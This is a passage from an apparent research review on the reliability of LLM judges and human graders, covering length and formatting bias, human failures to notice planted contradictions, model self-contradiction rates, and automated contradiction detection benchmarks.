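Suppose two models are equally good, so q and h are both zero, but one writes much longer answers, which makes the length term 0.8. The judge then prefers the wordier model with probability 1 / (1 + e^−0.8), or 69%. Without the length term, the probability would be 50%.

The regression cannot separate the effect of filler from that of substance. If a model's longer answers win because they cover more of the question, φ includes that effect too, and the correction removes credit the model deserved. Finding out why a judge prefers longer answers requires an experiment.

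### Two measurements of the same judges

Soumik's *Judging the Judges* (2026), which shares its title with an earlier paper by Thakur and colleagues, tested five judges on 50 pairs of answers. Each pair contained an original answer and a longer version written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was told to elaborate without adding facts. The originals averaged 64 words and the longer versions 178. An unbiased judge should call each pair a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the longer answer minus the share in which it prefers the shorter. For example, a judge that prefers the longer answer in 33 pairs, prefers the shorter in 11 and calls six ties scores (33 − 11) / 50, or +0.44.

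In their comparison of 21 judges, Norman and colleagues measured verbosity bias using existing pairs of answers from MT-Bench, without altering them. They calculated the correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict. The correlation was below 0.011 for every judge, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

All five of Soumik's judges were also among the 21, so the choice of models doesn't explain the gap between the two results.

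| Judge | Padding, basic prompt | Padding, prompt with rubric and reasoning | Correlation on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.56 | 0.001 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.32 | 0.003 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.36 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.28 | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.14 | 0.004 |

With 50 pairs, chance can easily move a score by 0.14 in either direction. The scores of Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are still clear evidence of a preference for longer answers, but Claude's −0.12 could be chance, since it means Claude chose the shorter answer only six more times than the longer one. One of the paper's main claims, that all the judges preferred shorter answers, contradicts these scores and is probably left over from an earlier analysis that confused an answer's position with its length.

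When Soumik gave the judges more elaborate instructions, asking them to score five criteria and reason step by step, four of the five judges preferred longer answers more strongly than before, and GPT-4o went from roughly neutral to +0.28. This may be because the rubric included completeness and depth of reasoning, and an elaborated answer may appear stronger on both.

The padding test comes closer to holding quality fixed but doesn't fully do so. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the version meant to be longer was shorter than the original, so the longer answer was the original, with no added filler. The added text may also have been useful to readers.

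The MT-Bench pairs differ in quality as well as length. A judge that favours length could show no correlation between length and its verdicts if the longer answers are slightly worse on average, and a fair judge would show a positive correlation if they are better. The correlation would also understate a bias that matters only when two answers are about equally good, because it includes pairs with a clear winner.

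But dilution alone probably can't account for the gap. In Soumik's sample of 400 MT-Bench pairs, human graders called 24% ties. If Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured the longer answer in those pairs as strongly as in the padding test, and length was unrelated to its verdict in the rest, its overall preference for length would be 0.24 × 0.40. The correlation would then be near 0.1, about 40 times the measured value. Either length in natural answers affects judges differently from filler, or something else in the MT-Bench pairs offsets the preference. Norman and colleagues plan to release the individual verdicts, so other researchers could calculate the correlation for the tied pairs alone.

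The MT-Bench result shows only that length hardly predicted these judges' verdicts on one set of answers. Norman and colleagues used a single prompt, turned off or limited the models' reasoning where they could, and warn against assuming that length bias has disappeared. They still recommend that evaluators stop prioritizing it under standard pairwise prompts. That seems premature, because a simple padding test found a strong preference in two of the same models. Leaderboards also often compare models of similar quality, so even a bias confined to close calls could change the ranking.

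Neither result applies directly to long-form answers. The padded answers averaged under 200 words, far shorter than the outputs in LongJudgeBench. Judges' accuracy on that benchmark often fell as outputs got longer, but not on every dataset.

### When the longer answer really is better

Choosing the longer answer is reasonable when the extra text is useful. To test whether the judges recognised this, Soumik took 25 thorough answers averaging 485 words and cut each one at the end of a sentence, leaving about 40% of the text. With the basic prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the full version every time, GPT-4o 96% of the time and Llama 88%.

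These scores mean little without the padding test, because a judge that always chose the longer answer would also get 100%. Claude chose the longer answer in all 25 pairs where the extra text completed the answer, but showed no clear preference for length when the extra text was mostly filler. Gemini 2.5 Pro also chose every complete answer, but its +0.40 on the padded pairs suggests that length itself influenced some of its verdicts. Its padding score would have been +1 if it had always chosen the longer answer.

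The test is easy because more than half of the answer is missing. In practice, a long answer is more likely to omit one important point and cover everything else at length. A harder test would pair such an answer with a short one that includes the point, so that a judge could not succeed by choosing the longer answer.

It is also unclear whether formatting makes an answer better. Soumik gave the judges 50 pairs of answers, each with the same content in plain prose and with headings, lists and bold type. On the same kind of score, the preference for formatting was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude, +0.40 for Llama and +0.10 for GPT-4o. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, so the order of the answers does not explain the preference.

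To find out whether readers share this preference, Soumik and a volunteer compared 30 of the pairs. They chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while four of the five judges chose it 73–97% of the time. The human figure is uncertain because it comes from only two people, who agreed on barely half of the pairs. The judges' preference also depended on the subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude chose the formatted version of every mathematics answer, but their preference scores on creative writing were only +0.25 and 0. Headings and lists may make a worked solution easier to follow, so part of the preference could be reasonable. Soumik recommends giving all answers the same formatting before a judge compares them, which is sensible when the grade is meant to measure only correctness.

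## Planted contradictions and what human readers miss

In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, readers caught some wrong answers because the model defended one option and then the other. Readers can catch errors this way only if they notice the contradiction. Psychologists have measured how often readers notice contradictions by planting them in texts. Because the researchers know where each one is, they can count the misses, which is impossible with ordinary answers without a full list of the errors.

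### Contradictions in adjacent sentences

Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982), in *The illusion of knowing*, gave 94 psychology students three short texts each, on the Black Death, currency devaluation and politics in the media. In two of the three, the last sentence contradicted the one before it. The students knew the texts could contain contradictions and had to search for them. Beforehand, an experimenter read a practice text aloud and pointed out its two contradictions. The students worked at their own pace with the whole text in front of them. When they found a contradiction, they wrote down the numbers of the two sentences and explained the conflict. After each text, they rated their understanding from 1 to 4.

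Half of the students read one-paragraph texts, and the other half read the same paragraphs after two introductory ones. The researchers also varied whether the last sentence presented the contradictory information as known or as new. The text on politics, for example, said that voters' preferences often fluctuate. One version then explained "this stability in the opinions of the electorate", as if the text had already mentioned stability. The other version said that confusion keeps people out of politics, "thus stabilizing political opinions", which presents stability as a new conclusion.

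| Length of text | Contradictory information presented as | Contradiction missed | Missed, with understanding rated 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One paragraph | Known | 5 of 47 (11%) | 3 of 47 (6%) |
| One paragraph | New | 15 of 47 (32%) | 7 of 47 (15%) |
| Three paragraphs | Known | 17 of 47 (36%) | 11 of 47 (23%) |
| Three paragraphs | New | 29 of 47 (62%) | 24 of 47 (51%) |

Glenberg and colleagues use the term "illusion of knowing" for a missed contradiction combined with a high rating, shown in the last column. Longer texts and new phrasing both made it significantly more common. The paper's abstract and data link the illusion to new phrasing, but a sentence summarizing the results contradicts them by linking it to known phrasing.

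Low confidence was a weak sign that a student had missed the contradiction, and weaker still in the longer texts. With one paragraph, students rated their understanding 3 or 4 in 10 of the 20 cases where they missed the contradiction and in 57 of the 74 where they found it. With three paragraphs, they did so in 35 of the 46 cases where they missed it and in 40 of the 48 where they found it, so they were almost as confident when they missed it as when they found it.

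Students also reported contradictions in consistent texts, at a rate of 17% with one paragraph and 30% with three. This increase counts against the idea that students missed more in longer texts because they were more reluctant to report contradictions. In the three-paragraph group, 18 students never had the illusion, 23 had it once and 6 had it twice. That is almost exactly what chance would produce if all 47 were equally prone to it, so a few careless readers do not account for the results.

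### Why phrasing and context matter

According to Glenberg and colleagues, readers try to connect each statement to something they have already read. When they read "this stability", they look back for an earlier mention of stability and find fluctuations instead. They do not look back in this way for a new conclusion, so they add it to the topic without checking it. Introductory paragraphs supply more ideas to which the last sentence could connect, and most of these do not conflict with it.

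The researchers suggest that readers have this misplaced confidence because they assume they understand a text until something goes wrong, such as meeting an unfamiliar term. A contradiction they never notice does not disturb this assumption.

This account fits the effect of phrasing well, but length may have had an effect simply because students with three times as many paragraphs to search gave each sentence less attention. The experiment cannot separate these two explanations. Glenberg and colleagues also expect that introductory paragraphs could help readers trying to grasp a text as a whole, for example before an essay examination. If they are right about phrasing, chatbot answers are difficult to check for contradictions, because a closing line that begins with "therefore" presents its content as new.

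Two earlier, unpublished studies by the same researchers used a 1,600-word text, which is closer in length to a long chatbot answer. A sentence near the end contradicted something readers could infer from the earlier part. Nobody told the readers to look for contradictions. In the two studies, 92% and 95% of them were confident that they understood the contradictory passage. In the second study, the researchers interviewed the readers afterwards, and none said they had noticed the contradiction without reporting it. Many of these readers may not have understood the earlier part, since only 47% were confident about the middle passage.

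### Slowing down without noticing

Readers can react to a contradiction without becoming aware of it. In *Effects of Inconsistent Information on Text Processing*, Baker and Anderson (1981) had 90 students read three-paragraph history passages on a computer, one sentence at a time. They changed a single word in the middle paragraph so that either its main point or a detail conflicted with the rest. In a passage on the economy of the Moslem world, the main-point version opened by describing poverty, then described successful industries and flourishing agriculture. The detail version said that all industries were in private hands and, immediately afterward, that the government owned the textile industry.

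The students spent longer on the conflicting sentences than on the same sentences in consistent passages. The researchers later showed them the middle paragraphs again and asked which sentence, if any, was inconsistent. About two thirds of the responses were correct. The rate was similar for main points and details, although a false main point conflicted with the whole paragraph and a false detail with only one sentence. Warning half of the students before they started reading made no difference.

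About 64% of the students who picked the right sentence said they had noticed the problem when they first read the passage. If these reports are accurate, students noticed roughly four in ten inconsistencies on first reading, found about a quarter only when they went back to look, and never identified the remaining third. Students who had slowed down at a conflicting sentence were no more likely to identify it later than those who had not.

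Singer, Spear and Rodrigo-Tamarit (2023), in *Text validation*, studied this gap between reading times and awareness. They first confirmed that readers slow down at inconsistent sentences. When readers had to judge whether each sentence was consistent with the text, they missed almost half of the inconsistencies. In a third experiment, which turned the same sentences into direct questions, readers did about as well on the inconsistent items as on the consistent ones, so they had evidently taken in the facts.

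Singer and colleagues propose that readers check a text automatically and can detect a conflict this way without becoming aware of it. The result suggests that asking graders a specific question, such as whether the answer says the pool will be full in time, may reveal a conflict that asking them generally to check for consistency does not.

### How far expertise protects readers

Experts might do better because they know what a text should say. Psychologists test this with the Moses illusion, named after the question of how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many people answer "two", though they know the ark was Noah's. In *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, Cantor and Marsh (2017) gave biology and history graduate students questions from both fields that contained similar errors, such as "In what US state were the forty-niners searching for oil?" (They were searching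 for gold.) The students had to watch for errors as they answered.

In Cantor and Marsh's experiment, students missed fewer errors in their own field but still missed some, even when the wrong words were bold and underlined, so they probably did not skip those words. Cantor and Marsh conclude that even experts sometimes judge a statement by whether it seems right, without retrieving what they know. The errors contradicted the reader's knowledge rather than another part of the text, so the experiment shows only that people who know a subject can still miss errors in it.

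Peer reviewers, the experts who assess papers for scientific journals, read much longer texts. In a test described in the Peer Review Congress's *1997 Abstracts*, Godlee, Gale and Martyn introduced eight weaknesses into a paper that a medical journal had already accepted, and received reports from 221 of the journal's reviewers. The median reviewer commented on two of the eight, and nobody commented on more than five.

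Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, ran a larger trial with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. They planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three papers. On average, reviewers found 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the major errors in the three papers, or 29% to 33%. Short training courses helped only slightly.

Reviewers may notice errors that they don't report. One recipient of a paper with eight planted errors told Times Higher Education that they had listed three fatal flaws and offered a fuller review on request. But stopping early can't explain all the unreported errors. In the trial by Schroter and colleagues, reviewers who did not reject the papers had less reason to stop after a few fatal flaws, yet they found fewer errors than reviewers who did. Fewer than 40% of those who did not reject the papers identified a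 biased method of assigning patients to treatments, compared with more than 60% of those who did.

Reviewers also differ in skill. Callaham writes in *JAMA*, a medical journal, that reviewers whom editors rated highly reported twice as many flaws in a test manuscript as those they rated poorly.

Experts also choose different points to raise. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, compared reviews of 82 papers, averaging 8,820 words, from *Nature* and related journals. One human reviewer raised only 25.8% of the points that another raised about the same paper. One expert's comments are therefore far from a complete list of a paper's problems, but the figure is not a detection rate, because reviewers select what to mention and some of their points are suggestions.

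The errors planted in peer-review trials are weaknesses of method and not necessarily contradictions. Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015), in *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, studied contradictions already present in a published report on a stem-cell treatment for heart failure. They asked 260 people, from medical students to professors, to look for them in the report's tables and figures. The readers typically spent about 20 minutes.

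The researchers or readers identified 39 discrepancies in the report. On average, a reader found 4.7% of them, and 62% of readers found none. One discrepancy could be detected with a single subtraction. A measure of oxygen use fell from 1,546 to 1,539, a change of −7, but the table gave the change as −29.3. In another case, the report apparently included patients who had died or dropped out of the trial among those examined later.

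Half the readers were medical students, but experience helped only modestly. Readers who had published research and spent at least the median time still found only 11.5% of the discrepancies. Many readers had not done what the researchers asked. Only 30% said they had looked for discrepancies in both main tables, while many others had compared the treatment groups or looked for possible conclusions. A grader asked to check an answer's consistency could similarly, and easily, end up following its argument instead.

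Most chatbot prose is easier to check than these tables, because finding many of the discrepancies required arithmetic. The 95% miss rate therefore probably overstates how often readers miss verbal contradictions, but it is a useful warning about answers with many figures. The researchers had found 37 of the discrepancies through prolonged analysis before the study began, and the readers found two more.

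### Inconsistent explanations from a chatbot

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) examined how contradictions affect people who use a chatbot's answer. They recruited 308 people online to answer difficult factual questions with two possible answers. Each person saw eight responses from a fictional chatbot called Theta. Half of the responses were wrong, and half included an explanation. ChatGPT wrote the explanations, and each response was under 180 words.

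The researchers planted no contradictions, but three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted the answer they were supposed to support. One response said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which put Brazil's share at about half. None of the explanations for correct answers contradicted itself.

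| Theta's wrong answer came with | Participants who gave the same wrong answer |
|---|---|
| A consistent explanation | 83.3% |
| An inconsistent explanation | 69.7% |
| No explanation | 73.2% |

Participants relied less on wrong answers when the explanation was inconsistent than when it was consistent. Kim and colleagues also say that participants relied less on wrong answers with an inconsistent explanation than with no explanation, but that difference is only 3.5 percentage points and could easily be due to chance. The contradictions may have just cancelled out the persuasive effect of an explanation.

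About seven in ten participants still gave the wrong answer after receiving an inconsistent explanation, although all three inconsistent explanations contained the facts needed to correct that answer. Participants also rated these explanations fairly highly as justification, at 5.13 out of 7 compared with 5.59 for consistent ones.

The study did not measure how many people noticed the contradictions. In a final questionnaire, 19 participants wrote that they had disagreed with Theta when its responses were contradictory, but others may have noticed and not mentioned it. The change in reliance allows a rough estimate. If everyone who noticed a contradiction rejected the answer, and the others accepted it as often as they did answers with consistent explanations, the share who noticed would be (83.3 − 69.7) / 83.3, or about 16%. The true share is higher if some people noticed and accepted the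 answer anyway.

The choice of questions may also explain part of the drop in reliance. Only three questions had inconsistent explanations, and people may have been less inclined to believe the wrong answers to those three for other reasons. A fairer test would give each participant one of two versions of the same explanation, either with or without the contradiction.

### From readers to graders

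None of these studies had people grade a chatbot answer of several paragraphs that contained a planted contradiction, so their miss rates can't serve as estimates for graders. A trained grader with a clear task and enough time should do better than the participants did. Many graders are specialists, whereas most of the experiments on contradictions used students or members of the public. The students in the study by Glenberg and colleagues received course credit and Theta's users a flat fee, so neither group earned more by being accurate. On the proofs in the Open Proof Corpus, two graders disagreed on fewer than 10% of verdicts, although a grader needs to find only one serious error to fail a proof.

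A reference answer also helps because a grader can compare each statement with it, while readers in the experiments had to compare two statements with each other. A grader can use the reference to mark the "Yes" in the pool response wrong without noticing that it conflicts with the 24 hours. This advantage disappears if the grader stops reading after finding a statement that matches the reference.

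Contradictions are harder for graders to catch in long answers. Students missed up to 62% of contradictions in a text of only three paragraphs, where the two conflicting sentences were next to each other, while the outputs in LongJudgeBench average about 7,000 words. Contradictions may also be much rarer in ordinary answers than in an experiment that puts them in two texts out of three, and graders who rarely find one may stop looking. A rubric could remind them to check for contradictions, but one that doesn't mention consistency directs their attention to other things.

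### Three ways to misread an inconsistent answer

A grader can miss a contradiction by never connecting the two passages, by keeping only the one that fits, or by reconciling them in a way the text doesn't support. Some of the evidence for the last two comes from what readers remember. In *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text*, Otero and Kintsch (1992) had people read short paragraphs with contradictory statements and later recall them. Many readers failed to notice the contradictions, and in recall they often left out one or both of the statements or explained the conflict away.

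Otero and Kintsch explain this with a model of reading in which people take in a text's statements and then settle on an interpretation that gives some more weight than others. Readers who miss a contradiction go through the same process but trust their overall interpretation, or their earlier beliefs, too much, so a statement that does not fit gets too little weight to change the interpretation.

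Baker and Anderson describe an earlier study by Baker in which readers also resolved conflicts for themselves. The texts contained inconsistent facts, unsuitable connecting words and unclear references, and students identified only 38% of these problems. Some students had inferred something that removed the problem, some had given the text a meaning its author did not intend, and some had decided the problem was too trivial to resolve.

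All three misreadings can occur with the pool response, which opens with "Yes" and later derives a filling time of 24 hours when the limit is 20:

- **Never connecting the passages.** The grader reads both statements but does not compare 24 with 20. The "Yes" seems to answer the question, and the 24 hours seems to be a detail of the calculation.
- **Keeping only the passage that fits.** A grader who is impressed by the correct derivation remembers the 24 hours, forgets the "Yes" and passes the response. Another grader decides from the first word that the response is wrong, pays little attention to the derivation and fails it.
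- **Supplying a reconciliation.** The grader assumes that "Yes" meant the pool would fill eventually, or that the chatbot was describing what would happen with the drain shut. Either would make the response consistent, but the response says neither.

Readers who reconcile a contradiction themselves are the hardest to criticise, because people normally give a speaker the benefit of the doubt. But a user who takes the "Yes" literally will expect a full pool after 20 hours.

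A recall test might show which misreading occurred, which the verdict alone does not. After the verdict, an evaluator could take the response away and ask the grader whether it said the pool would be full in time and how long it said filling would take. A grader who never connected the passages may remember both statements and notice the conflict only when repeating them. A grader who kept only one passage will have trouble recalling the other. A grader who reconciled them will recall both, along with a link between them, and the evaluator should then ask the grader to find that link in the response.

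## How often models contradict themselves, and whether models can detect it

How much missed contradictions matter depends on how often chatbots contradict themselves. That rate is hard to measure because someone first has to find the contradictions. Some researchers have instead provoked them by asking a model for the same fact twice, but the resulting rates don't measure how many ordinary answers contradict themselves.

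### Writing the same sentence twice

Mündler, He and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*, found self-contradictions in 17.7% of ChatGPT's sentences. They asked ChatGPT and three other models to describe 30 subjects in the style of an encyclopedia. Then they had each model write an alternative to each of its sentences:

1. Software reduced the original sentence to a subject, a relation and an object, such as "He", "was born" and a date.
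2. The researchers removed the object.
3. They showed the model the sentences that came before the original, but not the original itself, and asked it to write the next sentence and fill the gap.
4. Annotators decided whether the original and the alternative could both be true.

ChatGPT first wrote that William T. Freeman, a computer-vision researcher, was born on August 15, 1955, and then that he was born in 1960. Wikipedia gives 1957, so both sentences were wrong. Both sentences were wrong in 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictions.

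A user who asks about Freeman sees only one of the two sentences. The 17.7% is the share of sentences for which ChatGPT gave a conflicting alternative, so it measures how unstable the model's knowledge is. A description could have such an alternative for every sentence and still be consistent. The method also compares only sentences for the same position in the text, so it can't find conflicts that a reader could see between, for example, the second sentence and the ninth. GPT-4 had the lowest rate of the four models, at 15.7%, and the small Vicuna-13B had the highest, at 22.9%.

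Liu, Sanyal and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Contradictory Reasoning Evaluation and Detection*, looked for contradictions within single responses. Models had to work out whom a pronoun referred to in a short sentence and explain their answer. In one example, a cleaner gets mad at a farmer "because she brought lots of dirt". The model explained that the farmer had brought the dirt but then concluded that "she" was the cleaner.

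When the models saw no worked examples and gave their answer before their reasoning, the rate for GPT-3.5 ranged from 28% to 60% across datasets. For Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model included in a revised version of the paper, it ranged from 6% to 12%. Each figure comes from only 50 questions.

These rates are too high as estimates of true contradictions, because the researchers also counted right answers with faulty reasoning. One response argued that "his" refers to an attendant because "his" is a male pronoun. That is a bad argument, but no two statements in it conflict. On the dataset where GPT-3.5's rate was 60% (30 of 50 responses), only seven answers were wrong. At least 23 of the 30 responses counted as self-contradictory therefore ended with the right answer, and a grader who checked only the answers would have passed them.

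### Rates for newer models

In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (June 2025) tested whether models' answers to separate questions were consistent with each other. For example, they asked which of two people was born first, for every pair in a group of 20. If a model puts A before B, B before C and C before A, its answers form a loop and at least one of them must be wrong. Their inconsistency score estimates the share of answers that would have to change to remove all the loops.

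For historical figures from the distant past, the score was 14.7% for o4-mini, 13.7% for GPT-4o and 9.5% for DeepSeek-R1. For recent figures such as Steve Jobs, it was 3.7% for o4-mini and about 1% for the other two. The models were apparently inconsistent mainly about dates they had learned poorly.

A model can also give different facts in a short answer and a long one. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) asked models for the same facts in single-sentence answers and in one long answer. Almost all the models were more accurate in the short answers. In the long ones, facts requested later in the prompt were more often wrong, and one mistake made the next more likely.

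None of these studies measured how often a single ordinary answer contradicts itself, but two experiments described earlier give rough indications. Contradictions appeared in about 2% of the responses in part of Buchan's sample, and in three of the 24 explanations that Kim, Vaughan and colleagues used. Both figures come from research on other questions and rest on two or three cases each.

Measuring the rate properly would require annotators to apply a strict definition to a large sample of ordinary answers. They could use the test by Wang and colleagues (2026) described earlier, which covers four forms of contradiction:

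- The response gives two incompatible answers, for example by identifying an object as a bronze *zun* and ending with "bronze *ding*" (two kinds of Chinese vessel).
- It assigns mutually exclusive properties to the same object.
- It gives two values for the same quantity, such as a date or an angle.
- It contains a derivation that conflicts with the final answer and never withdraws it.

The pool response comes closest to the fourth form.

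### Why the search is hard

To be sure that no two statements in an answer conflict, a grader must compare each one with every other. An answer with n statements has n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Ten statements give 45 pairs and 60 give 1,770, so an answer with six times as many statements requires about 39 times as many comparisons. A grader can skip most pairs because they concern different things, but still has to decide which ones to skip, and an answer may describe the same thing in different words several paragraphs apart.

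Checking every pair of statements can still miss a contradiction among three. Suppose a chatbot writes that a pool holds 48,000 litres, that it gains 2,000 litres an hour, and that it goes from empty to full in 20 hours. Any two of these statements can be true together, but all three can't, because adding 48,000 litres at 2,000 an hour takes 24 hours. Lin and colleagues give a spatial example: A is to the left of B, B is to the left of C, and C is between A and B. The number of groups of three grows quickly, from 120 for ten statements to 34,220 for 60.

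Mündler and colleagues avoided this growth by comparing each sentence only with its own alternatives, so the number of comparisons is proportional to the length of the text. Detecting contradictions in a description still used 79 times as many tokens as writing it.

### Checking one claim at a time

Another way to avoid comparing pairs is to verify each statement separately. FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a well-known method of this kind. Claim-by-claim checking typically has five steps:

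1. Split the answer into single statements.
2. Rewrite each statement so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "he" with a name.
3. Find evidence about the statement in a source document, a reference work or on the web.
4. Decide whether the evidence supports the statement.
5. Report the share of statements that have support.

In principle, this procedure exposes every contradiction, because at least one of the conflicting statements must be false, and a checker that judged every statement correctly would find it even without noticing the conflict. In practice, a contradiction can still be missed at several steps.

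The first step, splitting the answer into statements, can lose one side of the contradiction. In the pool response, the opening "Yes" is not a full sentence, so the program may drop it. The remaining statements are all true, so the response gets a perfect score. If the program instead turns "Yes" into "The pool will be full within 20 hours", the checker can mark that statement false.

Rewriting can separate a statement from the person or condition it was about. Suppose an answer about the second president of the United States says that John Adams died in 1826 and that he won the Pulitzer Prize for Music in 2003. The second statement is true of a composer with the same name. Once "he" becomes "John Adams", a checker that sees one statement at a time can find good evidence for both and pass them, even though the answer falsely describes a man winning a prize 177 years after his death.

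There may also be no evidence online for or against a statement. In the study by Mündler and colleagues, 35.2% of ChatGPT's contradictions concerned information that people could neither confirm nor refute online. If a checker leaves such statements out of the score, it leaves out both sides of the contradiction.

Even when a grader correctly marks a statement as false, the final score can change little. If an answer contains 40 statements and only the conclusion is false, it scores 97.5%, the same as if its only error were a wrong date in a side remark.

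Comparing claims with a source can still work very well for finding errors that conflict with it. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) built a checker around a small model that only classifies whether one text follows from another. The checker links the claims in an answer to sentences in the source and looks for conflicts and missing support. It found 92.7% of the errors people had marked in answers based on retrieved passages. A language model judge given the same passages found 91.5% and raised about a third more false alarms. On news summaries, which paraphrase their source, the small model did little better than chance.

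### Detection tests with planted contradictions

Researchers can also plant a contradiction in a text and ask a model whether the text contradicts itself. Lin and colleagues gave models a set of statements, not all of which could be true, about the relative positions of objects on a map. They asked how two of the objects were related and told the models to reply "INCONSISTENT" if the statements contradicted each other. Across 380 trials, GPT-4o gave that reply 15% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 58% and o4-mini 99%.

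The gap between GPT-4o and o4-mini is far too large to be chance, but the test had two weaknesses. All the descriptions were contradictory, so a model that always replied "INCONSISTENT" would have scored 100%. The number of trials, 380, is also the number of ordered pairs among 20 objects, which suggests that the trials were different questions about a single set of positions. If so, o4-mini could reliably recognise one contradiction, but its 99% score doesn't show that it would find 99% of others.

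Small models still have trouble with these tasks. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested 16 open-weight models, placing the contradiction before or after a chain of reasoning. Most failures were wrong answers, and few were due to a response or prompt exceeding the length limit.

Ordinary prose is a better test for grading. The ContraDoc dataset contains 891 news articles, Wikipedia articles and stories, which average about 38 sentences each. Researchers planted one contradiction in each of 449 documents and left the other 442 unchanged. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on this dataset, and *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Sol. Liu and colleagues also used ROSCOE, a set of 755 step-by-step solutions, 89 of which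 people had labelled as contradictory.

| Texts | Model and method | Contradictory texts flagged | Consistent texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContraDoc | GPT-4o, asked once | 76% | 40% |
| ContraDoc | GPT-4o, then asked to review its answer | 67% | 14% |
| ContraDoc | GPT-6 Sol, asked once | 69% | 13% |
| ROSCOE | GPT-6 Sol, asked once | 37% | 7% |

On ContraDoc, GPT-6 Sol did only about as well as GPT-4o, a 2024 model, did when GPT-4o could review its first answer. This probably understates what GPT-6 Sol can do, because Liu and colleagues (2026) tried only one prompt, which asked for a verdict and a probability with no explanation. But many evaluators use judges this way, since short verdicts cost less.

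A judge's usefulness also depends heavily on how common contradictions are. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers contradict themselves, and a judge performs as GPT-6 Sol did on ContraDoc. It would catch about 35 of the 50 and miss the other 15, and it would also wrongly flag about 124 of the 950 consistent answers. Only about one flag in five would be correct.

Some contradictions are much easier to detect than others. GPT-6 Sol caught 93% of those created by inserting a sentence into a ContraDoc document, but only 53% of those created by replacing one. This is probably because an inserted sentence can directly contradict a statement still in the text. A replacement removes the original statement, so a reader may have to infer the conflict from the surrounding sentences. GPT-6 Sol caught 90% of contradictions involving a negation or a number, but 40% of those involving an opinion or emotion.

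On ROSCOE, it did well on arithmetic problems but performed close to chance on most of the others. Some of the misses there may not strictly be contradictions, because annotators used the same label for incoherent reasoning.

An evaluator also cannot rely on the judge's reported confidence to identify doubtful verdicts. Across the five kinds of error that Liu and colleagues (2026) tested, GPT-6 Sol reported at least 90% confidence in 69% of its mistakes. People who reviewed only the verdicts below 90% confidence would miss those mistakes.

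A judge may also flag a contradictory text for the wrong reason. Tan and colleagues told GPT-4o to quote the sentences that conflicted. It flagged 76.3% of the contradictory documents but quoted the planted sentence in only 53.6%, so about 30% of the documents it correctly flagged were flagged for some other reason. A person can check the quoted sentences much faster than they can read the whole text, and would catch most of these cases by doing so.

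Researchers tried to improve the quotations by deleting the sentences GPT-4o had quoted and asking it to look again, repeating this until it found no more contradictions. It then quoted the planted sentence in 63.4% of the documents, but the average number of sentences it quoted per flagged document rose from about two to 6.4. After a final step in which GPT-4o discarded the weaker candidates, the average fell back to about two, and the share of documents in which it quoted the planted sentence fell to 57.1%.

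Test designers also have to make sure the contradictions they plant are real. *RankJudge* (2026) generates conversations in which a chatbot subtly contradicts something it said earlier, for example by changing "primary factor" to "one of several factors". A judge that found no contradiction there would arguably be right, because the primary factor can be one of several.

### Errors in financial documents

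Financial reports are a harder test because they are longer and contain many figures. He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, planted 4,123 errors in 973 documents, most of them Chinese. The errors ranged from impossible dates to conflicts between distant passages, such as growth of 10.9% in the text but 5.7% in a table below it. A model got credit only if it identified both the sentence and the type of error.

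GPT-4o had the highest overall F1 score of the models tested, at 48.3%, but scored 38.0% on the category that includes contradictions and calculation errors. As on ContraDoc, its main weakness was flagging too much. It found 57% of the errors in that category, more than the human experts' 44%, but only 28% of its flags were correct, compared with 85% of the experts'.

Scores were generally lower for longer kinds of document. The best model's F1 was 16.7% on company bylaws, which were among the longest, and about 60% on industry research reports, which are short. These documents also differ in subject and in the errors they contain, which could also affect the scores. He and colleagues ran the GPT models in May 2025, so newer models may do considerably better.

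### Why a consistent answer can still be false

A contradiction proves that an answer contains an error, but an answer can also be wrong without contradicting itself. Suppose a chatbot misreads the drain time in the pool question as 12 hours instead of 8. It calculates a net rate of 1/6 − 1/12 = 1/12 of a pool per hour, concludes that the pool fills in 12 hours and answers "Yes". The steps are consistent, but the answer is wrong. Statements are consistent if they could all be true in some possible situation, even if it isn't the one the user asked about. For example, Lin and colleagues imagine a coherent world in which every country lies at the North Pole and covers one square metre.

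Kumar and colleagues measured how much this limits a judge that is given only an answer. One of their examples comes from RAGTruth, a dataset of answers that models wrote from source material and in which people marked the errors. A user had asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the system replied that its retrieved passages did not give enough information. A judge checked this reply three times without the passages and found no errors. When given the passages, it pointed out that one of them listed a price of $100 to $300 per square foot.

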